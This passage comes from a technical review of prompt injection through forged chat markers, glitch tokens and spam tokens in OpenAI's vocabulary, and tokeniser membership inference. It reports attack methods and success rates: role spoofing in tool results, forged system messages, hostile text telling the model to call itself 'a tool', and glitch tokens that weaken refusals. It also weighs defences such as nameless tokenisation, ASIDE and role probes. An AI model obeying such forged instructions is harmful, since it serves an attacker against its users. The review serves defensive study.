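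Deng and colleagues were still right that appearance matters on Qwen3-8B. When Zhan and colleagues capitalised the first letter of each ordinary-text marker, success fell by 39 points on Qwen3-8B and by less than 10 on every other model. With one alternative forged block, Qwen3-8B obeyed in about 94% of cases whether or not the markers were special tokens. The null result is best read as specific to one model and one way of measuring, and it is weak evidence about Llama or GLM.

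### Frontier models and markers made of ordinary text

Large commercial services generally encode markers in outside text as ordinary tokens, so an attacker can't insert real special tokens. Edelman and colleagues tested whether imitations are enough for an attack. In what they call role spoofing, the hostile text is written to look like a message from the user, in both its wording and its markers.

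Models sometimes refuse a request whoever makes it, so the researchers also measured how often each model carried out the attacker's task when the user asked for it directly. These are the results for AgentDojo's office tasks:

| Model | Task completed when the user asks | Task completed when a tool result contains the forged message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
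| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and both Gemini models treated the forged request almost like a real one. The researchers also built a simpler set of tasks that gave models less reason to refuse. On those tasks, the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time on five of the six models and 72.5% on the sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

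These rates come from tests that favour the attacker, who could put any characters into a tool result and have them arrive unchanged. AgentDojo normally writes tool results in the YAML data format, which escapes certain characters. With YAML, the attack failed on Claude Opus 5 but still worked on GPT-5.4, at 87% of the rate for real requests. With JSON, another common format, and with line breaks and quotation marks escaped, the attack worked on both models at about 83% of that rate. The choice of format can therefore block an attack on one model, but it isn't a general defence.

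These results are consistent with the finding that special tokens add 39 to 66 points. Edelman and colleagues measured what an attacker can achieve without special tokens, and could not measure what the tokens would have added on closed models. Zhan and colleagues measured what the tokens add, using a fixed forged block that nobody had tuned to work as plain text. When they let the attacker search for better markers, encoding the real markers as ordinary text reduced the best success rate by no more than about 12 points. A special token is a very strong cue to who is speaking, but it is one of several, and a careful forgery can succeed without it.

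#### Style as a cue

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models identify speakers mainly by style. They built role probes, which use a model's internal activity to estimate the role it assigns to each token. They trained the probes on the same web texts wrapped in the markers of five different roles, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the markers, not the topic or tone.

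They then applied a probe to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b. On average, the probe gave the model's written reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% without any markers and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as one user message. The probe still identified the text as reasoning because it was written like reasoning. In a separate test of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most.

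This does not explain every case, because Zhan and colleagues found large effects without changing style or text. Edelman and colleagues' results suggest that models rely on different mixtures of cues. They showed models a conversation and asked whether a given snippet came from a tool. One version had misleading content but no fake markers, and another had fake markers around random web text. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong about misleading content but failed on fake markers, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes on the content. The answers depended somewhat on the question's wording.

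### Nameless tokenisation

Yang and colleagues propose a defence that does for special tokens what the parameterised query does for database commands. A "nameless" token keeps its number and its vector, but no text can produce it. The server proceeds as follows:

1. It makes a copy of the tokeniser and empties the table that links markers to special tokens. It also switches off the automatic insertion of start-of-text tokens. The copy can still split any text.
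2. It fills in the chat template with a placeholder where each message belongs.
3. It cuts the result at the markers that the template wrote, and inserts their reserved numbers directly.
4. It puts the messages back and gives each stretch between two markers to the copy in one piece, role names included. Ordinary text therefore splits exactly as it did before.

The guarantee is easy to state. Let C be the set of reserved numbers that the template uses, and let E(t) be the set of tokens that the copied tokeniser produces from a text t. Then, for every possible t,

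E(t) ∩ C = ∅

The two sets share no tokens. In the recipe example, C contains 900, and the copy cannot convert #NEW# to 900. The defender doesn't need a list of attack strings. Yang and colleagues also tested this on 16,415 altered versions of real markers. Ordinary tokenisers produced a reserved number for 27.3% of them, tokenisers with the usual setting for 5.1%, and nameless tokenisation for none.

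This defence works only if the table is the only way to reach the reserved numbers. Zhan and colleagues, who built a similar defence, point out that Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has five tool markers in its main vocabulary, where ordinary merging can rebuild them. For such models, they use an encoder that considers every possible split of the text, rules out those containing a reserved token, and picks the remaining split with the fewest tokens. With a byte-level vocabulary, at least one split always remains.

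They also warn against bypassing the table by calling the BPE component directly. This appears to work on plain English, but it silently loses leading spaces, drops some accents and returns nothing for emoji.

The guarantee covers only special tokens, so it doesn't stop hostile instructions written in plain language. It also doesn't apply to a service that accepts token IDs from its customers.

#### What it costs and what it made worse

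On text without markers, nameless tokenisation produced the same tokens as the ordinary tokeniser, so it has no drawback there. Accuracy on the three tasks was 88.9%, compared with 89.1% for the ordinary tokeniser, and the researchers attribute the difference to random variation in one model.

The treatment helps when someone has a legitimate question about markers, such as a developer who pastes in a log to find a fault. The researchers wrote 200 questions that asked models to copy, identify, count or redact the markers in a block of text. The table compares the results with those of three simpler treatments. It also shows how often three forgeries succeeded when the system message gave no warning.

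| Treatment of markers in outside text | Questions about markers answered correctly | Forged user message | Forged system message | Forged tool result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 99.9% | 46.9% | 33.1% |
| Deleted | 2.2% | 74.6% | 64.5% | 34.0% |
| Replaced with a placeholder | 23.0% | 77.8% | 61.8% | 64.4% |
| Rewritten in full-width characters | 24.1% | 94.7% | 59.7% | 23.8% |
| Nameless tokenisation | 59.9% | 92.8% | 68.0% | 7.4% |

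Forged tool results became much rarer, with nearly all of the improvement coming from Qwen-3.8-27B. The success rate of forged system messages rose from 46.9% to 68.0% overall, and from 25.7% to 90.9% on Llama-3.1-8B.

The instruction's position probably explains this. When the forged markers are tokenised as special tokens, they move the instruction into a separate system message, followed by an empty user message. Several models did not act on an instruction placed there. If the markers are only text, the instruction stays in the user's message, where models tend to obey it.

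This side effect is real, but smaller than it looks from the numbers. An attacker would not have chosen the forged system message, because the same instruction without markers did better on average (62.5%). The side effect arises when the hostile text is in a user's message. In the tool results that Zhan and colleagues studied, by contrast, turning the markers of a forged system message into ordinary text sharply reduced its success on three of the four families. Yang and colleagues recommend nameless tokenisation as the default, which seems right for agents. A service that places documents directly in the user's message should also add a warning or some other defence.

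### Deleting or escaping markers

Forged user messages succeeded in 74.6% of cases under deletion, compared with 92.8% under nameless tokenisation, because deletion removes the markers' text as well as their token. This advantage holds only if the attacker spells the markers correctly. Yang and colleagues also tried misspelled markers that no filter on their list recognised, and these attacks succeeded in 93.0% of cases under every treatment in the table.

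Other ways of cleaning the text can backfire. Replacing each marker with a placeholder nearly doubled the success rate of forged tool results, and raised it from 0% to 76.7% on Ministral-3-8B. Escaping markers with full-width characters fails if a program then applies NFKC normalisation, which restores the markers. A service that uses both steps has to normalise before escaping.

In Chang and colleagues' tests, reminders in the prompt did little to stop attacks that used forged markers. Even when the researchers repeated the user's request, marked off the tool output or warned the model in advance, these attacks succeeded more often than plain-text attacks did with no defence. Separate detectors reduced the attacks but also stopped agents from finishing their work, because a detector that flags one passage discards the whole tool result.

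### Training on structured queries and separate embeddings

Another approach is to train the model to respect the boundary. The best-known version, StruQ ("structured queries"), puts the instruction and the data in separate parts of the prompt, each with its own reserved markers. A filter deletes those markers from the data, and fine-tuning teaches the model to ignore instructions in the data part. The filter has the same drawbacks as any other method that deletes text. How well the training works against new attacks depends on whether the model learns to rely on the real markers or only to recognise the attacks in its training data.

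Edelman and colleagues found evidence of the less reliable kind of learning. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B on their question about who said what, one with misleading content and the other with fake markers, then tested both on attacks neither had seen.

| Test | Accuracy before fine-tuning | After training on misleading content | After training on fake markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
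| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fake markers in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fake markers in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy learned to resist the kind of attack it had trained on but remained almost defenceless against the other. A two-layer toy model did even worse, because training it against misleading content made it vulnerable to fake markers that had not fooled it before. It had learned to pay attention to markers instead of content, but had never needed to tell real markers from fake ones. Edelman and colleagues accept that training on both kinds of attack together may stop the attacks they describe, but doubt that a model would learn the general rule from it.

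A model's designers could also mark the boundary in every token's embedding. Instructional segment embedding (ISE) adds a learned vector to each input embedding to indicate the token's role. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of tokens in the data part, so the same word has different embeddings as an instruction and as data. An attacker who controls only text cannot forge either signal, provided that the server labels the parts correctly. Yang and colleagues compared the two methods using models that the methods' developers had released, all versions of the same base model.

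| Test | No separation | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 86.1% | 85.1% | 74.7% |
| Success of a plain instruction | 7.4% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| Success of misspelled markers | 74.0% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Success of a forged user message | 61.1% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Success of a forged system message | 98.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| The same, with nameless tokenisation | 66.6% | 63.2% | 0.0% |

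ASIDE stopped virtually every attack but lowered accuracy by 11.4 points, a loss few companies would accept in a product. ISE lowered accuracy by one point and helped considerably against forgeries, though plain instructions succeeded twice as often. The effect of combining ISE with nameless tokenisation is unpredictable. The success rate of forged user messages fell from 26.0% to 2.0%, while that of forged system messages rose from 20.6% to 63.2%, so anyone who wants to use both should test them together. The comparison used only one base model, so it is unclear how much of ASIDE's accuracy loss comes from the method itself.

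### Probes that read the assigned role

The server always has the correct role label for each passage. If a role probe indicates that the model is treating part of a tool result as the user's words, the server can flag that part without determining whether the text is malicious.

Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model where a passage came from. This identified every injection until the hostile text included a request to answer "a tool" to any such question. Gemma 4 31B then identified almost none of the injections and Qwen3.5-27B a quarter, while probes on the same two models still identified all of them.

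Their probes were trained on whole artificial conversations filled with random tokens, so that only the structure distinguished one role from another, whereas Ye and colleagues used single web texts. A tool result's score is the highest score of any token in it, so an attacker can't lower it by adding harmless text. On tests that included AgentDojo, the probes caught more than 99% of the injections that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs, with no false alarms. Probes trained directly on examples of injections did worse.

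Probes trained by the earlier method were much less reliable as detectors. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) trained some on single web documents, as Ye and colleagues had, and used them to separate attacks from similar harmless text. They scored between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That test averaged readings from up to 16 positions in a passage, which can weaken the signal from a short forgery, so the different training data may not explain the whole gap.

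A role probe is unlikely to detect hostile text that doesn't imitate another speaker's message, such as a false claim in a document that leads the model to a bad decision. An attacker who knows about the probe may also find wording that misleads the model without changing the probe's output, as attackers have done with other detectors. Only the organisation that runs the model can use the probe, because it needs access to the model's internal activity.

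## Glitch tokens: from SolidGoldMagikarp to gambling phrases in ChatGPT

Forged chat markers work because models learn a few special tokens very thoroughly, but the same vocabularies contain glitch tokens, which the models have hardly learned. Most glitch tokens consist of ordinary characters, so anyone can type them. A model given one may misquote it, answer a different question or repeat itself indefinitely.

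### The 2023 discovery

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were grouping the tokens of GPT-2 and GPT-J by the similarity of their vectors. They repeatedly found odd strings near the centre of the whole set, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space in front. OpenAI's models often could not repeat these strings when asked. ChatGPT turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute", and other strings produced evasions or insults.

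SolidGoldMagikarp was a Reddit user who posted in a forum where people count upwards together, one number per message. Such text apparently made up enough of the tokeniser's training data for BPE to turn frequent posters' names into single tokens. Land and Bartolo found more usernames in GPT-2's vocabulary, such as TheNitrome and RandomRedditor.

SolidGoldMagikarp is faulty in only some of the models that have it as a token. It failed Land and Bartolo's test in GPT-J and Phi-2, which reuse GPT-2's tokeniser, but not in GPT-2 itself. This is probably because GPT-2's training text was more similar to the text used to build the tokeniser.

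### Why the vector stays untrained

A training step updates a token's row in the input embedding table based on the text only if the token occurs in that text. The row of a token that never occurs keeps its random starting values, which are usually small, unless the developers use weight decay. Many do, and it shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step. If each step took off 0.1%, an unused row would have 0.005% of its original length after 10,000 steps. The model then receives almost no information at the token's position.

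Output embeddings behave differently, because the model scores every token in the vocabulary at each step. Training lowers the score of every token that is never the right answer, in much the same way for each, so their output vectors end up pointing in a similar direction.

Besides mismatched data, BPE itself can cause glitch tokens because it keeps the pieces from which it builds longer tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, contains both "TheNitromeFan" and "TheNitrome". The tokeniser encodes the full name as the longer token, so the shorter one rarely appears on its own. A single file can also create a token. In the published tokeniser data of StarCoder2, a family of programming models, Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to one document that repeats a very long variable name. Another token, a Swiss German word, came from a list of Wordle solutions.

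### Finding them in the weights

These two effects give two ways to search for glitch tokens without reading any training data. For models with separate input and output tables, Land and Bartolo measure the length of each input vector and look for the shortest. If "bread" has the input vector (0.6, 0.8) and another token has (0.03, 0.04), their lengths are 1 and 0.05, so the second token is a candidate.

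Length is a poor guide when the two tables are tied, because the output side also shapes the vectors. In that case, the method averages the vectors of tokens that are certain to be unused, such as placeholders the developers reserved for later, to get a reference vector u. It then calculates the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between u and every other token's vector v. If two placeholders have the vectors (4, 12) and (6, 12), u is (5, 12) and has length 13.

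| Token | Vector | v · u | Length of v | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious token | (3, 4) | 15 + 48 = 63 | 5 | 1 − 63/65 = 0.03 |
| "bread" | (12, −5) | 60 − 60 = 0 | 13 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The suspicious token points almost the same way as the placeholders, which suggests that the model has never had a reason to produce it.

A low score only makes a token a candidate. Land and Bartolo then test the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with repetitive prompts that would make a normal token almost certain to come next. They confirm a candidate as a glitch token only if the model gives it a probability below 1% after every prompt.

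| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

The first two models share a tokeniser, and so do the next two. GPT-NeoX was trained on the same dataset as its tokeniser and has only 10 confirmed glitch tokens, while OLMo was trained on different data and has 178. Their vocabularies are nearly identical, so this difference is good evidence for the mismatch explanation. OLMo's training data is public, which also allowed a direct check. The scores closely followed how often each token had occurred in training, from the rarest to the most common.

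In most models in the study, 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary consisted of glitch tokens. Testing only the top 2% of tokens misses few of them in OLMo, where a test of all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191. It probably misses more in Qwen1.5, because 83% of the tested tokens failed and the next ones on the list would presumably have failed at nearly the same rate.

### Fragments of characters and improbable bigrams

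Those counts exclude tokens that contain only part of a character, because part of a character can't be written as readable text in a prompt. In UTF-8, the Japanese character 誕 is E8 AA 95 and 語 ("language") is E8 AA 9E. A token that contains only E8 AA could begin either of them or any of 62 others, and the next token determines which.

Some fragments are leftovers of BPE merges, like "TheNitrome". Others come from faulty data. The vocabulary of Cohere's Command R models contained pieces of the English flag emoji and its invisible tag characters, which Land and Bartolo traced to a program that converted flag images on Wikipedia pages into emoji. StarCoder2 instead lacks a token for the byte F1, so when text contains that byte, the tokeniser inserts the special token that marks the end of a document.

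A fragment can cause errors even if it was common in training. Eugene Jang and colleagues showed this in 2025 with "improbable bigrams", pairs of fragments that form valid text but almost never occur side by side. The model learned each fragment alongside its usual neighbours and processes it incorrectly next to an unfamiliar one. The same phrases caused far fewer errors when the researchers split them differently, so the characters were not the problem. A scan for tokens with untrained vectors would miss these pairs, because each fragment's vector can look normal.

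### Why a 2026 count is so much higher

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models. They asked each model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and classed a token as a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. By that standard, 17.17% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary and 11.86% of Qwen3.8-27B's are glitch tokens. Mistral-7B had the highest rate, 19.50%.

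The wider definition accounts for part of the difference from the earlier 0.1% to 1%:

| Tokens that fail | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,884 (6.8%) |
| Repetition or spelling | 16,579 (12.9%) | 23,706 (9.5%) |
| Any of the three | 22,026 (17.2%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |

Even on repetition alone, Llama-3.1-8B fails on about 21 times as many tokens as Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Much of the remaining gap must come from a difference in strictness between the two repetition tests. Tang and colleagues' test requires an exact copy, so a model that gives the right token a probability of 40% and a wrong one 45% writes the wrong one and fails. Land and Bartolo would not count that token, because 40% is far above their 1% limit. Their prompts also allow for a model that drops the space before a word, which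 an exact comparison treats as an error.

The larger figure therefore measures something other than untrained vectors. A model doesn't receive the individual letters inside a token, so it can miscount them in a word it otherwise handles correctly. Tang and colleagues reply that the failures are not just a general weakness at counting, because models pass the length test on at least 80% of their vocabularies. But a model's ability clearly matters too, since Llama-3.1-70B fails on 15,878 tokens, while the 8-billion-parameter version fails on 22,026 with the same vocabulary.

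Some failures affect practical work. One model correctly identified "fort awesome" as a library of icons, but when the words were joined as "fortawesome", a single token, it described a game about building forts. The researchers also gave five models three tasks involving glitch tokens: answering a question about a name, copying a string and completing an identifier in a program. The models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens.

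### Repairing tokens without changing the model

The simplest repair is to delete the BPE rule that creates the faulty token, so that the tokeniser leaves its parts separate. This harms other tokens that are built from it. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but BPE also uses it to form the normal token "Infrastructure". Without the rule, the tokeniser splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens and the model fails the tests on it. When Tang and colleagues deleted the rules for all of Llama-3.1-8B's glitch tokens, they repaired about 8,100 but broke about 10,300 normal ones.

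GlitchPatch edits the finished token sequence without changing the rules. If "rastructure" appears as a token, the program replaces its number with the numbers of other tokens that spell the same bytes. "Infrastructure" has its own number, so it stays unchanged. The repair depends on models tolerating unusual splits, which Zheng and colleagues documented.

Choosing the replacement takes most of the work, which happens before anyone uses the system. For each glitch token, the program lists possible splits into normal tokens, ranks them with a quick estimate and tests the best eight in full prompts. A split must pass one check each for repetition, spelling and length. The program then scores it on 12 further prompts:

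U = (prompts fixed / 12) − 2 × (prompts broken / prompts passed before) − 0.02 × (tokens added / 8)

Suppose a model passes 4 of the 12 prompts with the original token. Splitting that token into three, which adds two tokens, fixes six of the eight failed prompts but breaks one of the four that passed. The split scores 6/12 − 2 × 1/4 − 0.02 × 2/8 = −0.005, and the program rejects it because a split must score more than 0.05. If it had broken no prompts, it would have scored 0.495. The winning split must still pass four new prompts before it enters the table of replacements.

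Across the ten models, this repaired 85.10% of glitch tokens on average and cut their share of the vocabulary from 14.88% to 2.27%. Three earlier methods change the model itself, and in Tang and colleagues' comparison they did less well:

| Method | What it changes | Tokens repaired | Accuracy on practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | nothing | – | 45.2% |
| GlitchProber | the model's internal activity while it runs | 24.63% | 46.8% |
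| GlitchEdit | the token's vector, by mixing in those of normal neighbours | 58.39% | 51.9% |
| GlitchCleaner | a small trained add-on that glitch tokens switch on | 70.73% | 57.9% |
| GlitchPatch | the token numbers in the input | 85.10% | 67.8% |

The last column is the more useful measure, because GlitchPatch selects its replacements using the same three kinds of test that define a repair. GlitchPatch still shows the largest gain on this measure, although about a third of the answers remain wrong. The paper also reports that no normal token got worse, which follows from the design because the program never replaces normal tokens. Questions about words next to a repaired token are a fairer test of side effects, and accuracy on these changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

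GlitchPatch cannot repair about 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens because they have no other split. Developers also have to rebuild the table whenever they change the model or the tokeniser, which took between 20 minutes and about two hours on eight graphics processors. If a server re-encodes incoming tokens as a defence against odd splits, it must do this before GlitchPatch runs, or it will undo the repairs. GlitchPatch also changes only a model's input, so it would not stop a model from generating glitch tokens itself, as OpenAI's models may have done in 2026.

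### Spam in OpenAI's vocabulary

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o with the new o200k_base vocabulary. Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton, looked through its longest Chinese tokens and found that many were phrases from gambling and pornography sites. MIT Technology Review's report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, describes how such sites had planted their names on unrelated web pages, including one belonging to the US National Institutes of Health. The longest Chinese tokens in the previous vocabulary were everyday terms such as "life cycles".

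GPT-5 and the gpt-oss models still used GPT-4o's vocabulary in August 2025, according to *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A panel of experts classed 773 (46.6%) of the vocabulary's roughly 1,660 tokens of more than two Chinese characters as polluted. Of these, 459 referred to online gambling and 219 to sexual content. The researchers found 48 polluted tokens in the vocabulary of recent Qwen models and 17 in DeepSeek's, although both have far more long Chinese tokens.

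Gambling and sexual content together make up 41% in that count, while the paper's November 2025 version puts the share at more than 23%, according to Pinheiro (2026), in *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT*. Even the lower figure is well above the share in any other vocabulary in the study.

Zhang and colleagues also asked OpenAI's models to repeat and explain these tokens:

| Model | Repeats normal tokens | Repeats polluted tokens | Explains normal tokens | Explains polluted tokens |
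|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100.0% | 100.0% | 86.1% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 96.0% | 54.2% | 88.0% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7% | 51.7% | 90.2% | 46.2% |
| o4-mini | 92.6% | 36.8% | 91.4% | 39.7% |

GPT-4 Turbo uses the older vocabulary, which splits the same phrases into several shorter tokens, and it repeated every phrase. The newer models' problems therefore seem to come from the long tokens rather than the phrases themselves.

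### The gambling phrases of 2026

According to Pinheiro, a developer reported on 27 January 2026 that Chinese gambling phrases were appearing in the output of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, the developer, Ryan_Rosztoczy1, described finding them in messages and in a file that Codex had edited. Another user posted a log from 20 February in which GPT-5.3-Codex finished an answer in Japanese and added a lottery phrase. That user saw the fault only in long sessions, and an older Codex model did not show it on the same task.

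In February the phrases also appeared in the API, which other companies' programs use to access OpenAI's models. The forum post *Is ChatGPT hacked?* describes GPT-5.2 writing gambling advertisements in Chinese and some Thai when it should have called a tool. The model then repeated the tool's name until the developer restarted the server, and OpenAI charged for the output. The text included 天天中彩票APP (roughly, "win the lottery every day app"), a token that Land and Bartolo had listed as suspicious in 2024. In *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*, users of GPT-5.4 reported the same failure in a live service that handled insurance details.

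OpenAI's support staff asked in the Codex thread whether other models produced the same text, and later requested the IDs of affected requests. *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (ifanr), reports that OpenAI replied more fully on 25 July, acknowledging the issue and saying it expected a future model update to resolve it. Pinheiro dates this reply to 24 July, but time zones could explain the difference.

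In mid-August ordinary users began to see the phrases in the titles that ChatGPT generates for conversations. One chat about Albert Camus's essay on Sisyphus was titled "Explain Sisyphus's happiness", followed by the Chinese for "entertainment manager". 爱范儿 found that by September the phrases had become rarer in titles and had almost vanished from answers. But on 16 October Pinheiro received a notification about a conversation in Portuguese that began with three Chinese characters, the last two of which mean "online".

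#### What may have caused it

A break-in or prompt injection seems unlikely. The reports came from unconnected users of several products, and the developer in the February case had web search off and found nothing unusual in the system prompt. OpenAI also promised a fix in a later model, which suggests that the problem is in the model itself.

In most of the logs, the phrase appears between the name of a tool and the word "json", where the message format that OpenAI published for gpt-oss has a special token. In one log, the Armenian word for "commentary" comes just before the phrase, and the same format uses a channel named "commentary" for tool calls. The model seems to have produced ordinary tokens in place of special ones while writing a tool call. 爱范儿 similarly suggests that a small model writes the titles and often fails to produce the token that ends its answer. One title included what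 looked like the model's private reasoning about its word limit.

Settings may have contributed to the fault. In the February case, the developer had set the number of permitted tool calls to zero and turned off parallel calls, and could not reproduce the fault after removing both settings. The GPT-5.4 users also had parallel calls turned off. Perhaps the service blocked the special token while the model was still trying to call a tool, but two forum reports are weak evidence for that.

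None of this explains why the substitutes so often came from gambling advertisements. 爱范儿 proposes that OpenAI removed the spam from the model's training data but not from the tokeniser's. In this account, the model groups the unused tokens together as meaningless and outputs tokens from that group when it fails to stop. This is hard to reconcile with Land and Bartolo's findings on output embeddings. Training gives a very low score to tokens that are never correct, so tokens missing from the training data should be among the least likely to appear in the output.

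Zhang and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that the model did see the spam, but only in pretraining. On one news page in a public dataset, a gambling phrase from GPT's vocabulary appeared 67 times, at the top and bottom and next to similar phrases. A model trained on such pages would learn that one advertisement follows another, and later training would do little to correct it. This fits the long runs of phrases in the API logs better. But the researchers offered it as an assumption, checked it on a single page, and were explaining what models do when a user types such a token, not why one would appear unprompted.

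The link to the 2024 vocabulary is therefore plausible but unproved, as Pinheiro also concludes. Logs contain characters, not token numbers, so 天天中彩票APP could have been one token or several. OpenAI could settle this from its own records. Comparing other companies' models would also help, but accounts of them conflict. 爱范儿 writes that models with clean vocabularies never had the problem, while a reply in the forum thread *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text* says that Gemini and others have it too.

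### A security problem or a reliability problem?

The strongest evidence for a security problem comes from refusals. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them. With GlitchPatch, which leaves the wording unchanged, the figure fell to 6.1%. Most of the unsafe answers must therefore have depended on how the models processed those tokens. An attacker needs no special access, because typed text can produce most glitch tokens. StarCoder2's missing byte is a different kind of security flaw, because it lets anyone who supplies text insert a special token.

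However, glitch tokens give an attacker much less control than prompt injection. A glitch token stops the model from processing its input correctly instead of giving it an instruction, so the results are hard to predict. An attacker might use one to spoil an agent's work or run up a bill with endless output. For most users, though, glitch tokens are mainly a reliability problem. In the 2026 reports, the same harm occurred without an attacker when Codex wrote junk into a file, a live service stopped calling its tools, and a loop ran until someone restarted the server.

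They are also easier to guard against than injections, because a vocabulary is a finite list that its owner can test in advance. Companies that only use a model through an API can limit the length of every reply and reject tool calls that don't match the expected format. These measures would have contained most of the damage in these cases. 爱范儿 suspects that OpenAI now checks titles after generating them, which would explain why some still get through.

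Replacing the vocabulary would permanently remove the spam tokens but require retraining the model. For future models, Land and Bartolo recommend using tokeniser data that resembles the model's training data and checking for untrained tokens after a small trial run. They also suggest limiting how much a single document can add to a pair's count. With a limit of one, a gambling phrase that appears 67 times on the news page would count once. Spammers who post the same phrase on thousands of sites would still get it into the vocabulary, so developers would have to filter the data as well.

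## What a model's vocabulary reveals: training data, identity and hidden dimensions

Outsiders found the gambling spam in OpenAI's data because the company publishes its tokenisers, though not the text it builds them from. Many developers publish their tokenisers so that customers can predict their bills. A published vocabulary can also reveal the mix of languages in the text used to build it, or whether that text included a particular website. From the token counts and probabilities that a service returns with its answers, outsiders can identify an anonymous model or work out the length of its internal vectors.

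### Merge order and the mixture of data

BPE joins the most frequent pair at every step, so its merge list ranks pairs by how common they were in the training text. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokeniser joins a semicolon to a line break, which is common in program code and rare elsewhere. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) used such clues in *Data Mixture Inference* to estimate the share of each language or type of text in the training text.

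Suppose a tokeniser's data was English and German, and x is the English share. Samples of each language give these counts per thousand letters (the numbers are invented):

| Pair | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| e + n | 12 | 36 |
| t + h | 30 | 2 |
| c + h | 6 | 26 |

If the first merge was e+n, that pair was at least as common as t+h in the mixture:

12x + 36(1 − x) ≥ 30x + 2(1 − x)

This means x is at most 65%. If the second merge was t+h, it was at least as common as c+h, and the same calculation shows that x is at least 50%. Two merges narrow the English share to between 50% and 65%, and a real tokeniser has tens of thousands of merges. The samples never match the original data exactly, so some of the inequalities conflict. The method therefore finds the shares that violate them least.

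When the researchers trained their own tokenisers on ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points. It was about 1.3 points for five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, which share most of their vocabulary. The error for ten languages rose to about 1.7 points when the samples came from Wikipedia and the tokeniser's data came from the wider web.

Hayase and colleagues estimated that the training data for commercial tokenisers was 99% English for GPT-2, 63% code for GPT-3.5, 39% non-English text for GPT-4o and 58% code for the first two Claude generations. The broad figures fit what the companies had said about their models, but the finer ones are less certain. They estimated that books made up 7% to 26% of every tokeniser's data, including 15% for GPT-2, whose developers had not deliberately included any. Some of that may be carefully edited web text that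 resembles books.

Even a correct estimate describes the tokeniser's training data, which may differ from the model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the first Llama model's training data, while the estimate for its tokeniser is 23%. For Llama 3's tokeniser, Meta copied the first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's, so only the last 27,744 reveal anything about Meta's choices.

### Rare tokens and membership inference

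Membership inference means working out whether particular data, such as a publisher's website, was used in training. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, were the first to try it on tokenisers. They took 1.68 million pages from 4,133 websites, trained tokenisers on a random half of the sites, and tested whether an attacker could tell which half.

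Rare tokens can show whether a developer used a particular site. Suppose a string needs 100 occurrences to enter the vocabulary. If it appears 90 times elsewhere and 30 times on one site, it becomes a token only if the developer used that site. A common word would enter the vocabulary either way. Tong and colleagues give the real example of "davidjl", part of a Reddit username, which is a token in OpenAI's vocabularies. Merge order was useless for detecting a single site, because one site hardly affects the ranking of common pairs.

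The attacker doesn't know how often a string appears elsewhere, so they train "shadow" tokenisers on similar data, some with the site being tested and some without it, and compare their vocabularies with the target's. Researchers usually report the results as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen site from the training data gets a higher score than one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. Tong and colleagues' best attack reached 0.771 on a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the size of OpenAI's, and 0.882 on sites with 800 to 1,200 pages.

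Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, improved on this by measuring the share of a site's text made up of rare tokens, meaning those that few shadow vocabularies contain. They compare that share with what shadow tokenisers trained without the site would give. Their attack needs 8 to 20 shadow tokenisers instead of 96.

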